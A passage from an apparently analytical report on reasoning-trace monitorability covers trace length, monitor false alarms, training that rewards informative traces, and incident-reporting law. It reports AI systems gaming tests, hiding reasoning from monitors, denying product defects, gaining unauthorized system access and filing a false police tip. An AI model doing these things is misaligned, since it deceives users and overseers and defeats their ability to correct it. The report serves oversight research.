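The three L1 requests also test the setting itself, because they go to the same trained model and only the number in the prompt changes. On Qwen3-8B, raising the request from 512 to 3,000 tokens lengthened the average trace on a general-knowledge test from 235 tokens to 1,438. If longer reasoning were more transparent in general, NSG should have risen, but it fell from 30.6% to 25.3%. On Qwen3-4B it rose by less than 2 points. (Olmo3-7B's traces grew only from 783 tokens to 865, so it hardly tests the claim.)

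The medical cues give the opposite result. Qwen3-4B's traces revealed the cues' influence nearly as well at 3,000 tokens as before training, less well at 1,000, and worse still at 512. Together with the gpt-oss results on FACE-Eval, this supports the narrower claim that more reasoning can make a particular influence easier to spot but doesn't reliably make the model's decisions easier to predict.

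Trace length is an even worse guide when comparing different models. On the medical questions, Olmo3-7B at the 512-token request wrote longer traces than Qwen3-8B did after ThinkPrune, but it scored 0.49 and Qwen3-8B scored 0.83. On FACE-Eval, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Inkling at their lower settings wrote shorter traces than gpt-oss-120b did at high effort, and they had less unstated tailoring.

Lewis-Lim and colleagues found that detection depended more on how far a trace had shrunk relative to the same model's traces before training. A developer can use this comparison, but an outside auditor rarely has the earlier version of the model, and so usually can't tell whether a 400-token trace is the model's natural length or a tenth of it.

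### What remains unmeasured on frontier models

Most outside researchers can't run these tests on the leading hosted models because they can't see the raw traces. Mayne and colleagues measured explanations from models released in 2025, and Mobini and colleagues had only summaries. FACE-Eval included some very large open-weight models but tested the largest ones only near the top of their effort scales. Comparing the raw traces of GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 from low to max effort would show whether the gpt-oss pattern holds for them.

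Long agent tasks are another gap in the evidence. FACE-Eval tests one response after a tool call that the researchers wrote in advance. Lewis-Lim and colleagues considered a benchmark in which agents pursue hidden goals during complex work, but even 32-billion-parameter models couldn't complete its tasks reliably enough to test. An agent may also skip reasoning at the step that matters most, which an average over the whole run would hide. Claude Opus 4.7 often skipped reasoning when it cheated in UK AISI's tests.

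Developers are best placed to separate the effect of a low effort setting from the effect of training a model to reason concisely, because they have the raw traces and the model versions from before and after that training. They could give each version the same planted cues at every effort level and report blank traces separately from traces that contain reasoning but don't mention the cue.

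## How visible reasoning serves human oversight

An incomplete reasoning trace can still help the people responsible for a model. How much it needs to show depends on whether they are checking one answer, screening thousands of tasks for harm, or finding out why an agent went wrong.

### Checking one answer

Suppose someone asks for the monthly payment on a five-year loan of $20,000 at 6% a year, and the model answers $433. The number alone gives the borrower little to check. If the trace includes the line "20,000 × 1.30 ÷ 60", the borrower can see that the model calculated interest on the full amount for all five years. With most loans, the borrower pays interest only on what they still owe, which would make the payment about $387.

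This check works even if the written steps didn't cause the answer, because the borrower is testing the calculation and not the model. An explanation written for the user can therefore work about as well as the trace, and is usually easier to read.

The user, or an expert acting for them, needs access to the reasoning here. They may reject a correct answer because one step looks odd, and lose the time it takes to redo the work. They may also accept a wrong answer because the explanation looks tidy. The harm then depends on what they do next, and could be far greater for a drug dose than for a loan estimate.

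### Automatic review

Nobody can read every trace from a service that handles thousands of tasks a day. According to AISI, one frontier model typically monitors another, reading both its actions and its reasoning. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) explains that the system can block a flagged response, replace it with a safer action or send it for closer review. In August 2025, OpenAI disclosed that it monitored GPT-5's reasoning in real use, and it was the first frontier developer to say so explicitly, according to AEI's *Reading the Mind of the Machine* (2025).

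Visible reasoning can show why an agent took an action. If an agent deletes a folder of logs, the record of its actions contains the same command whether it was freeing disk space or removing evidence. The reasoning may show which, and may do so before the command runs. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that monitoring the chain of thought worked better than monitoring actions alone in practical settings.

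The monitor needs the full trace, and for hosted models usually only the model's developer has it. A company that builds a product on such a model can monitor the agent's actions and perhaps a summary of its reasoning, but otherwise depends on the developer's monitoring.

#### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose an agent service handles 10,000 tasks, of which 10 are harmful. An automatic reviewer catches 80% of the harmful tasks and wrongly flags 1% of the others:

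$$0.80 \times 10 = 8, \qquad 0.01 \times 9{,}990 \approx 100$$

The reviewer raises about 108 flags, and only 8 are real. This is still useful. If a person needs 15 minutes per check, reviewing every flag takes 27 hours, whereas reviewing all 10,000 tasks would take 2,500 hours.

| Situation | Flags | Real | Share real |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 108 | 8 | 7% |
| Reviewer catches every harmful task | 110 | 10 | 9% |
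| Reviewer wrongly flags only 0.1% | 18 | 8 | 44% |
| 100 tasks are harmful instead of 10 | 179 | 80 | 45% |

When harm is rare, the false-alarm rate determines most of the workload. The catch rate determines how many harmful tasks get through, which is two in the original example. Making the reviewer more suspicious usually raises both rates, so a developer has to accept more false alarms to catch more harm.

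A false alarm delays legitimate work and may expose an innocent user's conversation to a stranger. People who see a dozen false alarms for every real one may also start dismissing flags too quickly. A miss can be much worse, because the harmful action goes ahead and nobody knows to look for it.

### Investigating an incident

After an incident, the record of an agent's actions shows which systems it reached and what it did there, and its visible reasoning can help explain why. In UK AISI's investigation of Claude Mythos 5, for example, the model often reasoned that its targets were part of a simulation. If it believed this, it would need a different fix than if it had intended to harm real people, but the reasoning trace alone can't establish which was the case.

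Investigators need the original traces, because a summary may leave out the sentence that matters. An automatic monitor can discard a trace after reading it, but traces must be kept for investigations because nobody knows in advance which ones will be needed.

An evaluation can produce an enormous amount of text to review. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates a review tool on an evaluation that generated almost 13 million tokens. At three quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute, one person would need about 650 hours to read it all. The tool places events, subagent activity and labels written by a language model on one timeline, and lets reviewers trace each label back to its source. Pilditch and colleagues warn that using language models to interpret transcripts gives analysts a lot of freedom in how they reach a conclusion, which is why reviewers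 need these links.

In an investigation, a false alarm is a wrong explanation, which can lead a developer to retrain a model when the fault was a network error, or to blame a user for something the model did unprompted. A miss leaves the cause in place, so the incident can happen again.

### The case for keeping reasoning readable

Delaney, Guest and Araujo, in *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, argue that AI systems need to work through complex problems in steps, which gives people a chance to intervene if a step expresses a concerning intention. People can do this only if the steps stay in readable text. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, which draws on 25 expert interviews, describes designs that would move reasoning into a model's internal state. The experts disagreed about whether these designs will replace text-based reasoning. If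 they did, one of the strongest current sources of oversight would disappear.

Four interests compete with readability:

- **Cost:** Every reasoning token costs money, and a monitor has to process the trace again.
- **Speed:** A monitor that can block an action has to finish reading before the action runs. Reading afterwards avoids the wait but can only limit the damage.
- **Trade secrets:** Competitors can train their own models on visible traces.
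- **Privacy:** Traces can repeat what users wrote, including medical or legal details. Ansari notes that monitoring individual requests affects users' privacy in a way that monitoring a training run doesn't, and that the law on it is less developed than the technology.

Trade secrets and privacy are reasons to limit who reads a trace and how long a company keeps it, but not to make it unreadable to everyone. The reasons against readable text itself are cost and speed.

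Shortening reasoning traces may do only modest harm to their clarity and completeness at first. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, trained gpt-oss-120b to reason more briefly, which cut its average trace on hard science questions from 71 sentences to 24. A language model scored the traces from 0 to 4 for how understandable and complete they were, and the average fell from 3.79 to 3.48. A few traces could still have lost something important without lowering the average much.

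Reasoning may also become less readable without anyone choosing this. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) studied how well models perform without writing their reasoning and how well they can control what they write. OpenAI calls these imperfect proxies for monitorability, but concludes from them that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), which draws on pre-release tests of frontier models, reports that many of the properties that support monitoring are weakening, some faster than UK AISI had expected.

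### Why rewarding acceptable traces can backfire

If a developer penalizes traces that show bad intentions, training can remove the evidence without removing the bad behaviour. The model can avoid the penalty by changing its behaviour or by changing only what it writes. If the bad behaviour earns reward, changing only the text also keeps that reward.

Anwar and colleagues deliberately produced an extreme case with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that wrote short programs. Training rewarded the model for passing visible tests and used a monitor to put pressure on its trace. By the end, 86.3% of its programs passed the visible tests but failed hidden ones, which counted as cheating. A monitor reading the traces caught 1.4% of these programs.

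OpenAI and Anthropic have both described a policy of leaving the trace out of the reward in some training. This reduces the pressure on the reasoning but may not remove it. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* identifies two ways training only the output can still affect the reasoning. A model that learns to write safe-looking answers may start writing safe-looking traces too. Safe-looking traces may also make safe-looking answers more likely, so rewarding the answers reinforces the traces as well.

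### Rewarding traces for being informative

Anwar and colleagues propose rewarding a trace for how much it reveals about the output that follows. The model writes n traces and outputs for the same prompt. The reward for each trace is

$$\text{reward} = \frac{1}{\ell}\,\log\frac{p_{\text{own}}}{p_{\text{average}}}$$

where ℓ is the output's length in tokens, p_own is the model's probability for the output given the prompt and the output's own trace, and p_average is the average of that probability over all n traces. The reward is high if the output is much more likely after its own trace than after the average trace for that prompt.

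Suppose the output is the single token "B", and the model wrote four traces. "B" has a probability of 0.8 after its own trace and 0.2 after each of the other three. The average is 0.35, so the reward is log(0.8 / 0.35), or about 0.83. If "B" had a probability of 0.8 after all four traces, the reward would be 0, because knowing which trace the model wrote wouldn't help predict the answer.

The method caps the highest rewards in each group, so training concentrates on the least informative traces. It also penalizes the model if the outputs that follow a given trace differ too much from those of the original model. Without this penalty, the model could raise its reward by giving ordinary phrases private meanings.

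The training needs no list of bad behaviours and no monitor. Its main attraction is that the model has no particular monitor to learn to satisfy.

#### Repairing damaged traces

Anwar and colleagues first tried the method on three models whose traces had become less useful. Two were the gpt-oss-120b model with compressed traces and the cheating Qwen model. The third, a version of gpt-oss-120b acting as a customer-support agent, had learned to deny product defects and obscure its reasons.

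| Model and measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Compressed traces: score on science questions (0–4) | 3.48 | about 3.66 |
| Coding: programs that cheat | 86.3% | 26.6% |
| Coding: cheats caught | 1.4% | 37.4% |
| Coding: other programs wrongly flagged | 2.9% | 3.9% |
| Customer support: defects denied | 55.6% | 24.5% |
| Customer support: denials caught | 39.5% | 93.1% |

On the compressed traces, the method recovered 56% of the lost monitorability on the science questions, 42% on a general-knowledge test and 24% on competition maths, while keeping 73–82% of the token savings. The paper's summary that the method recovers "most or all" of the loss is therefore too strong for these traces. Simply rewarding longer traces was also competitive in this setting.

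The coding result is more impressive, and trace length explains little of it. In a matched comparison, a model rewarded for longer traces wrote about as much, but the monitor caught only 3.9% of its cheats.

However, much of the improvement came from the model cheating less. Undetected cheats fell from about 85% of all programs to about 17%. If the catch rate had stayed at 1.4%, the fall in cheating alone would have cut them to about 26%. Anwar and colleagues call a change in behaviour "replacement" and a more candid account of the same behaviour "revelation". Both are welcome here, but training intended only to make traces more candid can also change what the model does.

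The coding figures also show why a catch rate should be reported with a false-alarm rate. Without the penalty for drifting from the original model, the monitor caught 54.5% of cheats but wrongly flagged 20.1% of other programs. On 10,000 tasks with 10 harmful ones, those rates would produce about 2,000 flags, 5 of them for harmful tasks. The full method's rates would produce about 390 flags, 4 of them for harmful tasks.

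#### Models without damaged traces

The method also helped with a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model whose traces nobody had deliberately damaged. Monitors read part of a trace and predicted whether the finished answer would be safe. One monitor's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on safe and unsafe answers) rose from 63.8% to 74.6% on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. It rose by 5.3 points on each of two similar benchmarks. The traces became shorter on all three, so extra length can't explain the gains. The monitor was still far from reliable, since guessing would score 50%.

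Weaker evidence supports the claim that the training makes reasoning matter more to the answer. On the science questions, the share of the compressed model's traces with at least one clearly influential passage rose from 37.4% to 41.9%, but the uncertainty intervals overlap heavily.

#### What the reward can miss

The model could raise its reward by copying the answer into the trace. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026), which introduced this kind of reward, warned that extreme optimization could cause this. When Anwar and colleagues removed the copied answers they detected, their monitoring scores hardly changed.

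A more basic problem is that a trace can predict an answer well without including the real reason for it. Suppose a prompt mentions that most doctors favour diagnosis B, and this sways the model. A trace that contains only clinical reasons for B still makes the answer easy to predict, so it could earn a high reward despite omitting the doctors' opinion. The reward is therefore better suited to making traces show what a model is about to do than to making them show every influence on it.

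Anwar and colleagues acknowledge that they do not yet know whether the gains would persist after further training or under deliberate attempts at evasion. Training models this way is also harder on long agent tasks, where sampling and scoring alternative continuations takes a lot of compute.

### Whether accountability needs readable reasoning

*Suspicious Minds* (O'Keefe and Winter, 2026), published in the legal outlet Lawfare, argues that AI undermines accountability when it can't be monitored, and that advances in capability must not make AI harder to scrutinize. It opens with incidents from 2026. OpenAI agents spent several days gaining unauthorized access to the systems of Hugging Face, an AI hosting platform, and of OpenAI itself. Anthropic agents submitted a false tip to a real police department.

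An agent might break into a company's network because someone gave it a careless instruction, because it mistook the real network for a simulated one, or because it pursued a goal that nobody had given it. The record of its actions could look much the same in all three cases, but the remedies differ. Without readable reasoning, outsiders would find it harder to challenge a developer's account of why the break-in happened.

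The strongest reply is that accountability doesn't require access to anyone's reasoning. A court can hold a company responsible for damage its agent caused without establishing what the agent was "thinking", much as it can hold an employer responsible for an employee's actions. Developers can also prevent harm through controls on what agents do, such as blocking suspicious actions or rolling them back. These safeguards don't depend on a reasoning trace, which may be incomplete. Experts interviewed by UK AISI disagreed about whether monitoring actions and adding these controls will be enough to prevent harm.

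This reply is persuasive about compensation, and about harms that involve a recognizable action such as opening a forbidden file. It is weaker when every action looks ordinary, as when an agent writes a plausible but subtly flawed safety analysis. It also doesn't help a developer prevent a recurrence. O'Keefe and Winter's conclusion therefore seems right for investigation, but readable traces alone would not secure accountability. A misleading trace could make a developer's mistaken account more convincing, so investigators would still have to check the trace against the record of actions.

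### What current rules require

Laws in California, New York and Illinois require frontier developers to report certain safety incidents to state authorities. They also require the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks, and Illinois adds an annual independent audit. But LaRoche (2026) points out in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* that these laws don't specify what investigation must follow an incident or what evidence developers must keep. A developer could apparently report an incident on time without having kept any traces to examine.

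Some serious incidents don't trigger a report. California officials said the Hugging Face incident fell below the state's mandatory reporting threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Ansari notes that this threshold doesn't cover inference, so a developer can add a higher effort setting without changing whether a model crosses it. OpenAI notified EU authorities about the Hugging Face incident, but GovAI reports that EU rules don't require an independent investigation or routine sharing of lessons across the industry. A duty to report an incident also doesn't by itself give regulators the right to read the raw traces behind it.

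GovAI recommends that lawmakers specify the data that developers must preserve, require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents, and extend reporting to near misses. For reasoning models, a useful preservation rule would have to cover the original traces, the effort setting, and the record of the model's actions.

The voluntary guidance *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), from NIST, NSA and CISA, lists ten practices for developers and evaluators, including one on collecting, retaining and analyzing evidence and another on validating and securing monitors. It defines a control incident as an agent taking significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's limits. Actions directed by an attacker don't count as uninstructed, so investigators may need the agent's inputs and reasoning to classify an incident.

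The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) recommends that companies develop and publish tests of how well observers can monitor their models' reasoning, and that they treat such monitoring as one of several layers of defence. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), UK AISI offers to help the industry develop shared standards but doesn't seek to impose requirements. After agents in one of its own hacking tests acted against real people, UK AISI paused its highest-risk tests and added real-time monitoring (*Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026).
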